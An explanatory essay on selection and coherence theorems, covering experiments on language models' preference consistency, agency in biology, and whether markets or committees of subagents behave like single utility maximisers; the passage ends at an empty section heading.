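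*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme example. In the experiment, 82 models faced a voting dilemma between individual and group interests, described in two logically equivalent ways. Option B received 4.3% of the answers under one description and 68.8% under the other. Mazeika and colleagues had found that rankings stayed much the same when they changed the wording, language or labels, but they report those checks for only two models, GPT-4o and its smaller version. Rankings of hundreds of outcomes can also stay similar overall while answers to particular questions change. A single dilemma doesn't show how often a change of description shifts answers this much.

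Numerical judgments have similar problems. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate what a described person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The answers departed from this enough that the researchers doubt any single utility function can summarise them faithfully. These are judgments about someone else's preferences, so they bear more on using models as advisers than on what the models themselves prefer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between money now and money later, and describes models as extremely patient but unstable. Mazeika and colleagues had found an orderly pattern in such choices, but they excluded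 models without consistent answers from their main analysis.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, built a test that is harder to pass by fitting numbers afterwards. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, with one desirable or undesirable feature growing steadily stronger or weaker. If a model would rather see a forest recover than win a prize, it should also prefer a fuller recovery to the same prize. After checks by people and another model, they had 100 ladders. They had models choose between every rung and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a ladder and alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one rung to the next.

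The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of the time on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model with no post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. But when the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they had understood the order. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale. However, this comparison is harder to interpret because companies often train small models on the output of large ones.

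| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues emphasise the gains from reasoning, which are large in the GPT-5.4 family but small in two other models and negative in GLM-4.5. The pass mark is also an odd measure of coherence. A model whose choices otherwise rise steadily can fail because of one stray answer in twenty, and most models' choices did follow a rising curve closely. Yet a model whose choices don't depend on the rung passes, because its rate never falls. Opus 4.6 had the flattest curves, so its high score may partly reflect how little the changes affected its choices.

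The experiment most directly relevant to agency tested whether models work for the outcomes they rank highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged the entries in pairs without knowing which outcome each was written for.

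The entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because urging them to do their best produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The rankings therefore describe how these models answer questions about outcomes, but they don't seem to act as goals in other tasks.

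Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost, and they allow that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings. A model that thought the sponsor was fictional would also have had no reason to try harder. But when an equally fictional sponsor promised to fund something harmful, the entries got worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

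## Why the reasoning may reach systems that are not agents

An agent chooses actions that it predicts will serve its goal. A language model that ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't act to bring about the ones it ranks highly fits this definition poorly. Training still selected that model from an enormous range of alternatives, so a selection theorem may apply to it, depending on whether the theorem's premises require an agent.

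### Where the premises need an agent

Wald's theorem requires very little. Suppose an email company wants a filter that sends spam to a junk folder, and all the filter can check is whether a message contains the word "winner". The word appears in 60% of spam and 2% of genuine messages. A spam message that gets through costs the user 1 unit of annoyance, and a genuine message lost in the junk folder costs 10. There are four unrandomised rules:

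| Rule | Average loss per spam message | Average loss per genuine message |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver everything | 1 | 0 |
| Junk everything | 0 | 10 |
| Junk messages with the word | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Junk messages without the word | 0.6 | 9.8 |

Junking messages that contain the word dominates junking messages that lack it. The first policy is also Bayes-optimal for any prior that puts spam at between 25% and 96% of the mail. The filter therefore behaves as if it used a prior about how common spam is, although it may be just one line of code that searches for a word.

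The loss doesn't have to matter to the system either. The gardener's dead trays were her own loss, but the annoyance in this table is the users', and the filter would go on junking messages if nobody minded spam. The loss matters because the company compares filters and keeps the least annoying one. If the company tests them on a collection of mail that is half spam, their average losses are 0.5, 5, 0.3 and 5.2, so it keeps the filter that junks messages with the word. That choice is optimal under a prior of 50%, which is the proportion of spam in the test. Both the loss and the prior in this as-if representation describe the selection process, and nothing inside the filter has to correspond to them.

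The theorem also covers a base language model, which is trained only to predict text. At each step, its action is to assign probabilities to the possible next tokens. The less probability it assigns to the actual next token, the higher its loss. This setup doesn't require the model to choose words for their effect on a reader.

The simplest money pump needs only a system that accepts trades. Suppose a currency kiosk has fixed rates of €1.20 for a pound, $1.10 for a euro and £0.80 for a dollar. A customer can turn £100 into €120, then $132, then £105.60, and repeat this until the kiosk is empty. The owner has to correct the rates or go out of business, so selection removes inconsistent rates, although nobody would say that a kiosk prefers one currency to another.

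Gustafsson's more elaborate pumps do require something like an agent. His professor pays because she predicts her own later choices, which a list of rates cannot do. Thornley's defence against the pump for preferential gaps also requires the collector to remember what she has turned down. No money pump works on the spam filter, because it has nothing to trade.

### Artifacts instead of agents

No part of a selection theorem has to involve agency. One suggestion, recorded only in unsigned working notes, is that the programme should also narrow down the type signatures of strongly selected systems that aren't agents.

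DragonGod argues for this at more length in the review of Wentworth's post. DragonGod worries that theorems about agents may not apply to the systems that turn out to matter. The main example is base language models, which are powerful but don't fit the usual idea of an agent. DragonGod thought the first AI systems with general intelligence might come mostly from the kind of training that produces base models. That looks less likely now that companies also train their leading models at length to carry out tasks, but those models still start out as base models.

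DragonGod would replace "agent" with "artifact", meaning anything that an optimisation process produces. Artifacts include the human brain (produced by natural selection), trained models (gradient descent), the sorting algorithm quicksort (human design), and even the number 1.41421356237, which Newton's method produces as an approximation to the square root of 2. The programme would then look for two kinds of theorem. A constructor theorem starts from an objective and a range of possible designs, and derives what type of artifact selection for that objective will produce. An artifact theorem starts from a type of artifact and derives which objectives would select for it.

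Artifact theorems may be harder to find than constructor theorems. To find the square root of 2, Newton's method repeatedly replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and then 1.41421356237. It is easy to prove a constructor theorem for this process, which is that the guesses converge to the square root of 2 from any positive starting point. But someone who finds 1.41421356237 on a slip of paper can't tell whether the writer wanted the square root of 2 or the proportions of a sheet of A4 paper. Wald's theorem has a similar problem, since the gardener's choices couldn't show whether she thought frost was likely or thought it would be very harmful.

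DragonGod also wants constructor theorems to depend only on a process's objective and how strongly it optimises. With unlimited optimisation, only the objective would matter. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem is a counterexample. Given the same rewards, a learner that compares whole policies can end up taking one box while a learner that compares actions ends up taking both, however long they train. DragonGod could reply that the two learners have different objectives in effect, but finding those objectives would require the details of the process that the theorems were supposed to leave out.

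### Constraining a system and classifying it

The spam filter supports the claim that selection constrains systems that aren't agents, but not the more ambitious claim that a theorem could identify which selected systems are agents. If a theorem's conclusion holds for both the gardener and the spam filter, satisfying it is no evidence of agency. Extending a theorem to more kinds of system therefore makes it less useful for distinguishing agents from other systems.

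Selection can be strong without producing anything like a goal. On many beaches, the sand is mostly quartz because weathering destroys softer minerals first. This lets us predict that the surviving grains will be hard, but it gives us no reason to think they have goals.

To identify agents, a theorem would have to specify when selection produces them and when it doesn't. Wentworth mentions that organisms that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, which might be a starting point. In his follow-up post, he also discusses an informal argument from the paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* that varied environments favour systems that do some of their own searching.

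Suppose a safe has 1,024 possible combinations, so that finding the right one means halving the possibilities ten times. If every safe has the same combination, selection can complete the search in advance, and the survivors only have to dial the number. If the combinations differ and each safe has a clue on its door, no single number will open them all, so the survivors have to use the clue and do the rest of the search at the safe.

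Wentworth thinks fully formalizing this argument is a promising project. But variety alone may not be enough to produce an agent. For example, if each clue is the combination written backwards, a system that reverses digits will open every safe without searching for anything.

### A rock, a calculator and a bacterium

Wentworth wants descriptions of a system as a maximiser to have implications that are correct and not trivial. Such descriptions of a rock fail this test. Saying that it wants to stay where it is wrongly implies that it will try to return after a kick. If we say that it wants to go wherever forces push it, we predict only what mechanics already predicts.

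A marble in a bowl is a harder case, because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Samir Okasha (2022) recounts that the philosopher Ernest Nagel considered two features essential to goal-directedness: reaching an endpoint by different routes and persisting after disturbances. The marble has both, so Nagel had to add a rather obscure condition to exclude it. Okasha thinks attempts to define goals through outward behaviour have arguably failed.

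The marble is also a problem for Wentworth's test, since "it minimises its height" is correct and not obviously trivial. A better test is to change the surroundings. If the bowl has a small dent halfway down its side, the marble may stop there, although it could get lower by first climbing a millimetre. A system pursuing a low position would have a reason to climb out.

DragonGod accepts that we can describe any physical system as an agent in an environment, but sees nothing to gain from describing a calculator this way. If a calculator wanted to display the right answer, it would show 56 for 7 × 8, but the multiplication table predicts that too. It would also show 1 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, but some cheap calculators show 0.9999999. We can predict the 56 without opening the case, because manufacturers don't sell calculators that get 7 × 8 wrong. Selection is enough to justify the prediction, and assigning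 the calculator a goal doesn't improve it.

*E. coli* is a better candidate. It swims in a straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction, delaying the next tumble if the concentration of food is rising. Describing it as maximising its energy supply also leads to testable predictions. For example, it shouldn't spend energy making enzymes for a sugar that isn't there, and it does make most of its lactose-digesting enzymes only when lactose is present. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) notes that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to compute than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works. Such explanations have all of these advantages for *E. coli* and none for the rock.

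But the description fails elsewhere. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, because they fit the receptors it uses to detect food. Okasha discusses a similar case from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they respond to brightness, but selection probably favoured this response for a benefit correlated with brightness, such as avoiding predators. In the environments where selection took place, the cue and the benefit went together, so an as-if utility function could use either as its input. The two versions give different predictions only when somebody separates the cue from the benefit.

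The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test that comes closer to identifying agents. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then conditions it to find that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson calls the behaviour a habit, because it doesn't depend on whether the rat still wants the food. He also requires the animal to adjust when a different action starts to bring the food. Okasha considers this second requirement too strict, although Dickinson argues that rats meet both.

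The spam filter fails the lever test, because it would keep junking messages after its users had stopped minding spam. A bacterium that swims towards something it can't eat seems to fail a version of the test too. An experiment can therefore distinguish a rat from a spam filter, which Wald's theorem can't do, but it has to measure how behaviour changes when an outcome loses its value.

### Organisms, genes and groups

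Biologists often describe systems as agents without claiming that they have minds. They might say, for example, that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from animals that would eat it. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha calls this agential thinking: treating an evolved organism as if it were pursuing a goal, such as survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for achieving it. He generally defends applying it to the products of natural selection, but thinks that treating the process itself as an agent often leads to confusion.

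Okasha's main condition is unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, usually its fitness. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes destroy sperm that carry a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer viable sperm, but the trait spread because it benefits the X chromosome, not the fly. Similarly, an ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. This behavior benefits the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but not the ant.

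This condition concerns how an organism's traits evolved, so a cactus can meet it without a brain. It indicates when it is useful to describe something as an agent, not whether that thing chooses actions for their predicted outcomes. For example, the predatory spider *Portia* takes detours around obstacles to reach its prey, as if it had planned a route, but Okasha reports that experiments found it using a rule of thumb based on whether it could see horizontal lines. Attributing beliefs and desires to the spider would explain why the behaviour is useful but misdescribe the mechanism.

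Robert Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* questions how well unity of purpose identifies agents. In the red fire ant, workers with a certain genetic variant kill queens that lack it. A biologist could treat the variant as an agent eliminating a rival, or treat the workers as agents attacking queens that smell different. Wilson sees no need to treat the variant as the agent, since whole ants do the killing. He adds that if unity had to be complete, few organisms would qualify, because conflicts between genes are common. People also have conflicting purposes, and we still treat them as agents. In a later paper, Okasha requires only approximate unity, which avoids this problem but makes the condition less useful for deciding whether the gene or the organism is the agent.

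Groups fail the condition more often because their members compete with each other. According to Okasha and Paternotte's *Group adaptation, formal Darwinism and contextual analysis* (2012), Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen concluded that only groups of genetically identical members, and to a lesser extent groups that suppress reproductive competition, count as adapted units. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) is much more permissive. It counts any system that can promote its goals as an agent, including cells and social groups. It requires only persistence and flexibility from the lowest forms of intelligence, so it still needs a way to exclude the marble.

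### The cost of generality

Grafen has spent decades trying to give agential thinking a mathematical basis. In *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging* (1999), he tried to connect population genetics, which describes how gene frequencies change, with optimisation theory, which treats the individual as a maximising agent. In *A first formal link between the Price equation and an optimization program* (2002), he showed that each genetic model in a large class has a matching optimisation problem. He presented these links as a secure foundation for the principle that natural selection leads organisms to act as if maximising their fitness.

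The links are conditional statements. Under one of them, if some individuals solve the optimisation problem better than others, the change in any gene's frequency equals the gene's covariance with how well individuals do, so a gene spreads if its carriers tend to do better than average.

The sickle-cell gene shows how little this guarantees. Suppose that people with no copies of the variant have, on average, 90% as many surviving children as people with one copy, and people with two copies have 20% as many. If people mate at random, the variant's frequency stops changing when it makes up one in nine copies of the gene. About 79% of people then have no copies of the variant, 20% have one and 1% have two. Both versions of the gene do equally well on average, so the covariance is zero, neither version spreads, and Grafen's link holds exactly. But four in five people lack the best available combination,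 one copy of each version, and selection won't reduce that share.

Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, argue that such cases undermine what Grafen wanted from his result. Biologists who expect organisms to be well designed assume that selection has a wide range of designs to work with, and that genetics doesn't stop the best ones from taking over. Grafen's links require neither assumption, so they would hold even if both were usually false and good design was rare. He calls cases like sickle-cell exceptional, but the links don't show that they are. If the evidence that they are exceptional is the success of research that assumes good design, then that success, not the links, justifies the assumption.

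Okasha and Paternotte accept that Grafen may have proved as much as anyone can in a fully general setting, because the stronger claim is sometimes false. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* extends the project to more kinds of population, including populations in changing environments, but does not give explicit results about fitness maximisation. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept that maximisation is hard to establish in a fully general model but defend it as a framework for research.

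In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Jonathan Birch recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held while a trait evolved. For example, a population's average fitness reliably rises in models where a single gene affects survival, mating is random, and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. Average fitness can fall in models with two genes, because a gene that helps a parent may do harm in the combination that a child inherits. Even the conditions under which average fitness rises don't guarantee well-designed individuals. In the sickle-cell example, the population's average fitness is as high as random mating allows, but most people are still less fit than those with the best genotype.

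A selection theorem that applies beyond agents assumes less about the system, so it can conclude less unless it assumes more about the task or the selection process. If all we know about the spam filter is that no other rule dominates it, three of the four rules in the table remain possible. If we also know that the company tested the rules on mail that was half spam and kept the one with the lowest loss, only one remains. We can then predict what the filter will do without knowing how it works. Engineers often know how a system was selected because they wrote the test, but biologists usually have to reconstruct the conditions that an organism's ancestors faced.

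## Markets and committees without a single utility function

Wentworth concluded in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that in general no utility function describes financial markets, because a market's choices depend on its internal state, the distribution of wealth among its traders. Yet markets ought to be an easy case for the coherence theorems. Traders bet money on outcomes that anyone can check, and whoever finds a money pump will use it until it stops working. A market that survives this should act like a single expected-utility maximiser.

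Suppose Ann and Bob buy peppers and mushrooms at one coin each. Ann cooks two peppers with every mushroom, Bob cooks one pepper with every two mushrooms, and neither wants extras. If Ann has 60 coins and Bob has 30, together they buy 50 peppers and 40 mushrooms. If Ann first loses a 30-coin bet to Bob, they still have 90 coins between them and face the same prices, but they buy 40 peppers and 50 mushrooms. A single shopper with one favourite among the baskets that 90 coins can buy would buy the same basket both times.

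Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, discusses a similar market in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). The dialogue combines a public debate between Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, with a conversation Soares had with Wentworth the next morning. The market's figures don't work because an algebra error leaves it out of equilibrium. Soares objects that the inconsistency comes from looking only at totals. A market's preferences may depend on who gets what, and then "Ann has 60 coins" and "Bob has 60 coins" are different situations. Wentworth replies that the market still has no preference between them, because Ann won't give Bob 30 coins for nothing, and Bob wouldn't give them back if she did.

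### Decisions by veto

Wentworth therefore models such a system as a committee of subagents, each with a utility function of its own. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. The smallest interesting example has two members and three options:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| A− | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3 |

The committee swaps A− for A because both members gain. It refuses every swap involving B, because member 1 vetoes any move from A or A− to B, and member 2 vetoes any move from B to either of them.

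These could be the collector's egg, the egg minus a dollar, and the wedding album. The collector had to remember what she had turned down to avoid trading her way from A to A−, but the committee needs no memory because it never makes the first swap. More generally, no accepted trade lowers any member's utility, so no series of trades can leave the committee with an option that some member likes less than the starting point.

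No single utility function describes this behaviour. As in the collector's case, the refusals can't mean the options are equally good, because then A would be no better than A−.

The committee form covers any preferences without cycles, as long as there are finitely many options. We can draw an arrow from each option to every option the system prefers to it. Since there are no cycles, we can list the options so that all arrows point forwards, and we can treat each such list as one member's ranking. If the system prefers y to x, y comes later in every list, so every member approves the change from x to y. If it prefers neither, no chain of arrows leads from y back to x, so we can add an arrow from x to y without creating a cycle. Some list therefore puts y later, and by the same argument another puts x later, so at least one member vetoes the swap in each direction.

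The dimension of an ordering is the smallest number of committee members needed to represent it. The three options above need two members, but complicated orderings can need many more. One commenter pointed out that the number of possible world states grows exponentially with the number of atoms. Unless real preferences have a fairly simple structure, the committee might need more members than there are atoms.

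Preferences that depend on the past fit the model once we add hidden states. In Wentworth's example, someone prefers New York to Boston if he has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if he has come from Philadelphia. We can split New York into two states, "from Washington" and "from Philadelphia". He can't move directly between these states, so he has no preference between them, and the committee represents this missing preference in the same way as any other.

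This splitting needs a limit, because Shah's trick with histories of the universe works here too. If every state recorded the system's whole history, no state could recur, and even the professor who paid the dean $60 would count as a consistent committee. Wentworth answered a worry that committees can represent anything by saying that the absence of cycles is a demanding condition. That is true if the states are fixed in advance, as they are when the only hidden variable is the distribution of wealth.

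Wentworth's argument covers choices with certain outcomes. He conjectured that under uncertainty, an efficient system with hidden state is equivalent to a committee of Bayesian expected-utility maximisers, and he called this a wide-open problem. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already answered part of it. They dropped the completeness axiom from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and showed that one lottery is then at least as good as another exactly when every utility function in some set gives the first at least as high an expected utility. This is a veto committee for lotteries with known probabilities. It doesn't cover members who disagree about the probabilities, as traders usually do.

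The committee is also only an as-if representation, so a system that behaves like a committee need not contain subagents. Wentworth suggested that human behaviour might be closer to a committee's than to a single maximiser's, but people who talk about parts of the mind usually mean its internal workings. He guessed, without proof, that evolution would seldom produce committee-like behaviour without actual subagents, because rearranging subagents never introduces a cycle, while changes to other designs usually would. In a market, the members can be identified directly rather than inferred from behaviour.

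### What economists have proved

Economists often model all the consumers in a country as one person, the representative agent. In 1953, W. M. Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on total income, however people divide it. If Ann gives Bob a coin, their total income stays the same, so their total demand must too. At any given prices, everyone must therefore spend an extra coin in the same way:

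xᵢ = fᵢ(p) + yᵢ · g(p)

Here xᵢ is what person i buys, yᵢ is her income and p stands for the prices. People can differ in fᵢ, for example because some of them must buy medicine first, but they must share g. Ann and Bob don't share g, because she spends most of an extra coin on peppers and he spends most of it on mushrooms.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that individual rationality places few restrictions on a group's total excess demand, which is what people want to hold at given prices minus what they already own. A rational individual's excess demand varies continuously with prices, has a total value of zero because she spends exactly what her goods are worth, and depends only on relative prices. *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) gives Debreu's version of the theorem. For any function with those three properties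 and any minimum price above zero, some group of textbook consumers has exactly that function as its total excess demand at all prices above the minimum.

So a group can break rules that every member obeys. One such rule forbids choosing one basket when another is affordable, and then choosing the other when the first is affordable. Ann and Bob can break it without betting on football, because prices also redistribute wealth. Suppose Ann owns 100 peppers, Bob owns 100 mushrooms, and both trade with an outside dealer who charges one coin for a mushroom:

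| Price of a pepper | Ann's income | Bob's income | Peppers they end up with | Mushrooms they end up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 coins | 200 | 100 | 105 | 90 |
| ½ coin | 50 | 100 | 90 | 105 |

When peppers are expensive, Ann is rich, and she likes peppers, so the pair want more of them. At the high price they chose the first basket, although the second would have cost 285 of their 300 coins. At the low price they chose the second, although the first would have cost 142.5 of their 150 coins.

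Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked a different question. Economists usually give their representative agent the same kind of utility function as everyone else, V(x; a), where x is what a person gets and a is a trait such as aversion to risk. For this to be legitimate, the agent's utility from the average allocation should equal the weighted average of people's utilities:

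Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢxᵢ; ā)

They proved that if this holds for all allocations, V must have the form c·x + h(a), which is linear in the allocation. To see why, suppose two people have equal weights and each person's utility is the square root of her coins. If one has 100 coins and the other has none, their average utility is 5. If each has 50, it is about 7.1. The average allocation is 50 coins in both cases, so average utility can't be a function of the average allocation alone. The division of coins is irrelevant only if utility is linear and each extra coin is worth the same to everyone.

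If everyone shares the same consumption, as with a public park, V only has to equal h(a)f(x) + g(x). This weaker condition still excludes most of the functions that economists use. But a weighted sum of the members' utilities is a utility function, so a group that maximises it is still a single maximiser, though of a different kind from its members.

Some unsigned working notes on the selection theorems programme describe neither Gorman's result nor Jackson and Yariv's as very useful, because both assume something about the form of the representative agent's utility function. A selection theorem should assume only that the market as a whole is coherent, and derive what its members must be like. If the derived condition were very restrictive, most groups would be incoherent, and selection would have something to remove. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* searched the economics literature and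 found no general proof that a market lacks a coherent utility function. The table of peppers and mushrooms rules out a utility function over one market's totals, but not one over who gets what.

Fixing each person's share of total income changes the picture. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study people with homothetic preferences, meaning that someone who becomes twice as rich buys twice as much of everything. Let Eᵢ(p) be what it costs person i to buy one unit of utility. Then a single consumer reproduces total demand exactly, and her cost function E satisfies

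ln E(p) = Σ βᵢ · ln Eᵢ(p),

where βᵢ is person i's share of total income. Edmund Eisenberg had proved in 1961 that such a consumer exists.

Ann's dish costs 2p + 1 coins when a pepper costs p, and Bob's costs p + 2. If they always split their income equally, the formula gives E = √((2p + 1)(p + 2)). They buy 97.5 peppers and 105 mushrooms at the high price, and 105 peppers and 97.5 mushrooms at the low one. The second basket would cost 307.5 coins at the high price, more than the 300 they have, so the contradiction disappears. If the shares changed, the pair would act like a different consumer, which Gorman's condition was meant to prevent.

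A representative agent's preferences can also differ from those of its members. Kirman describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative prefers one situation to another while everyone it represents prefers the second. This can't happen in Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's setting, because the logarithm of the aggregate consumer's utility is, up to a constant, the income-weighted average of the logarithms of the members' utilities.

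### A market that updates like one Bayesian

Wentworth noted an exception to his claim about markets. A market is equivalent to a single Bayesian if all its traders follow the Kelly criterion, which means betting to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth.

Suppose Ann thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, Bob thinks there is a 40% chance, and each has 60 coins. They are both Kelly bettors, and they trade tickets that pay one coin if it rains. If a ticket costs m coins, a Kelly bettor who gives rain probability p stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on rain when p is higher than m, and (m − p)/m against it when p is lower. At a price of 0.6, Ann stakes half her wealth, or 30 coins, and Bob stakes a third of his, or 20 coins. The bets balance, because Ann's 30 coins buy 50 tickets at 0.6 and Bob's 20 coins buy 50 opposite tickets at 0.4. The price that balances the bets of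 Kelly bettors is always the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth.

If it rains, Ann has 80 coins and Bob has 40, so their shares of the wealth are 2/3 and 1/3. A person who gives equal prior probability to "Ann's forecasts are right" and "Bob's forecasts are right" also puts the chance of rain at 0.6. After rain, Bayes' rule gives Ann's hypothesis a probability of 0.5 × 0.8/0.6 = 2/3, the same as Ann's share of the wealth. If it stays dry, Ann's share and the probability of her hypothesis are both 1/4. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that, for any number of traders, each trader's wealth changes by the same factor that Bayes' rule applies to the corresponding hypothesis.

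This also limits how badly the market can forecast. After any number of days, Ann's share is her starting share of 1/2 times the probability she gave to the weather record, divided by the probability the market gave to it. Her share can't exceed 1, so the market gave the record at least half the probability she did. The same is true of Bob. The market's log score, which is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole record, is therefore never more than ln 2 (about 0.69) below the better trader's, however long they trade.

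The market still has hidden state, but it now works as a belief. Anyone who knows the starting shares, the forecasts and the weather record can calculate it, so the market depends on its past only through learning. Under other betting rules, the market no longer matches the Bayesian. If Ann staked everything on rain, one dry day would reduce her share to zero, while the Bayesian would still give her forecasts a probability of 1/4. The market also matches the Bayesian only in beliefs about the bets, not in tastes. If Ann and Bob spend their winnings on different dishes, the weather will affect which vegetables the pair buy, just as the football match did.

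A trader can learn well and still not survive in the market. *Learning in Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that this can happen even when the trader approaches the true probabilities and its total shortfall in log wealth grows only as fast as ln T over T rounds. If a rival's total shortfall stays below some fixed limit, the trader's wealth relative to the rival's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T.

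### Contracts that complete the preferences

Wentworth withdrew the main claim of *Why Subagents?* four years later in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell. Soares had convinced him that a veto committee passes up gains its members could get by making contracts.

Their example is a choice of pizza. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Each would do better on average if both gave up those vetoes, because they could then get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

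The committee with options A, A− and B has the same structure. Suppose it is equally likely to hold A− and be offered B, or to hold B and be offered A. With vetoes, it keeps what it has, and each member's average utility is 1.5. If the members agree in advance to accept either offer, they get B half the time and A half the time, and each member's average rises to 2.

The members may need to agree to randomize. Suppose the committee starts with B and is offered A in three quarters of cases, and starts with A− and is offered B in the rest. Accepting every offer would lower member 2's average from 2.25 to 1.5. But the members can agree to accept B for A− every time and A for B with probability 1/3. They then hold B exactly as often as before, and A replaces A− in the remaining quarter of cases. Member 1's average rises from 1.25 to 1.5, and member 2's from 2.25 to 2.5.

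Wentworth and Lorell argue that an opportunity of this kind exists whenever the group prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no such trio remains, the group already has a utility function. If it can't rank x against y or y against z, it can't rank x against z either, because y would then be the third option in a trio. Options the group can't rank against each other therefore share a tier, and numbering the tiers in order of preference gives the utilities. A group that keeps making these contracts until none is worth making ends up as a single maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

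The two growers, Ann and Bob, can make such a contract by agreeing in advance to split their income equally. Without it, over one day of expensive peppers and one day of cheap ones, they start with 200 of each vegetable and end up with 195, so the dealer gains five peppers and five mushrooms. Ann cooks 40 dishes on the first day and 25 on the second, and Bob does the reverse, so each averages 32.5. With the contract, each cooks 30 dishes on one day and 37.5 on the other, for an average of 33.75, and the dealer loses 2.5 of each vegetable. With fixed income shares, the pair also satisfy Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's condition, so together they behave like a single consumer.

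Wentworth and Lorell ask economists who deny that markets have a representative agent why they aren't rich yet. If the members of a market could all gain from a contract, someone could charge a fee for arranging it. But there are ordinary reasons why such contracts don't exist. Ann would do better by breaking the agreement when pepper prices are high, and she has less reason to grow peppers if Bob gets half the proceeds. Similar obstacles stop people from selling their future wages, so there can be lasting potential gains that no one is able to collect.

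### What the completed group maximises

If a group does complete its preferences, a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955 gives the form of its utility function. *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out the theorem's conditions. The group and each of its members have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, and every combination of member utilities is possible. The group is indifferent between two lotteries if all the members are, and it prefers one lottery to another if some members prefer it and none consider it worse. Under these conditions, the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights.

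Since the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its expected utility depends only on theirs. Mixing two lotteries averages the members' expected utilities and the group's in the same proportions. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

In the small committee, equal weights give A and B a utility of 2 each and A− a utility of 1. The randomised contract is optimal under those weights, but so is accepting A every time, which would make member 2 worse off than no contract. The members still have to bargain over how to share the gain, because the weights don't determine it.

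Harsanyi's assumption that the group itself maximises expected utility is also open to dispute. Suppose Ann and Bob each value cakes in proportion to how many they get. Any weighted sum of their utilities is then either highest when one of them gets every cake or the same for every division. If they have one cake they can't cut, they might both think tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to either of them. A group that strictly prefers the coin toss to both certain outcomes violates the independence axiom. Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967, and economists have argued about the theorem's ethical meaning ever since. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) belongs to a line of work that also allows the members to have incomplete preferences of their own.

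### Will the members make the contract?

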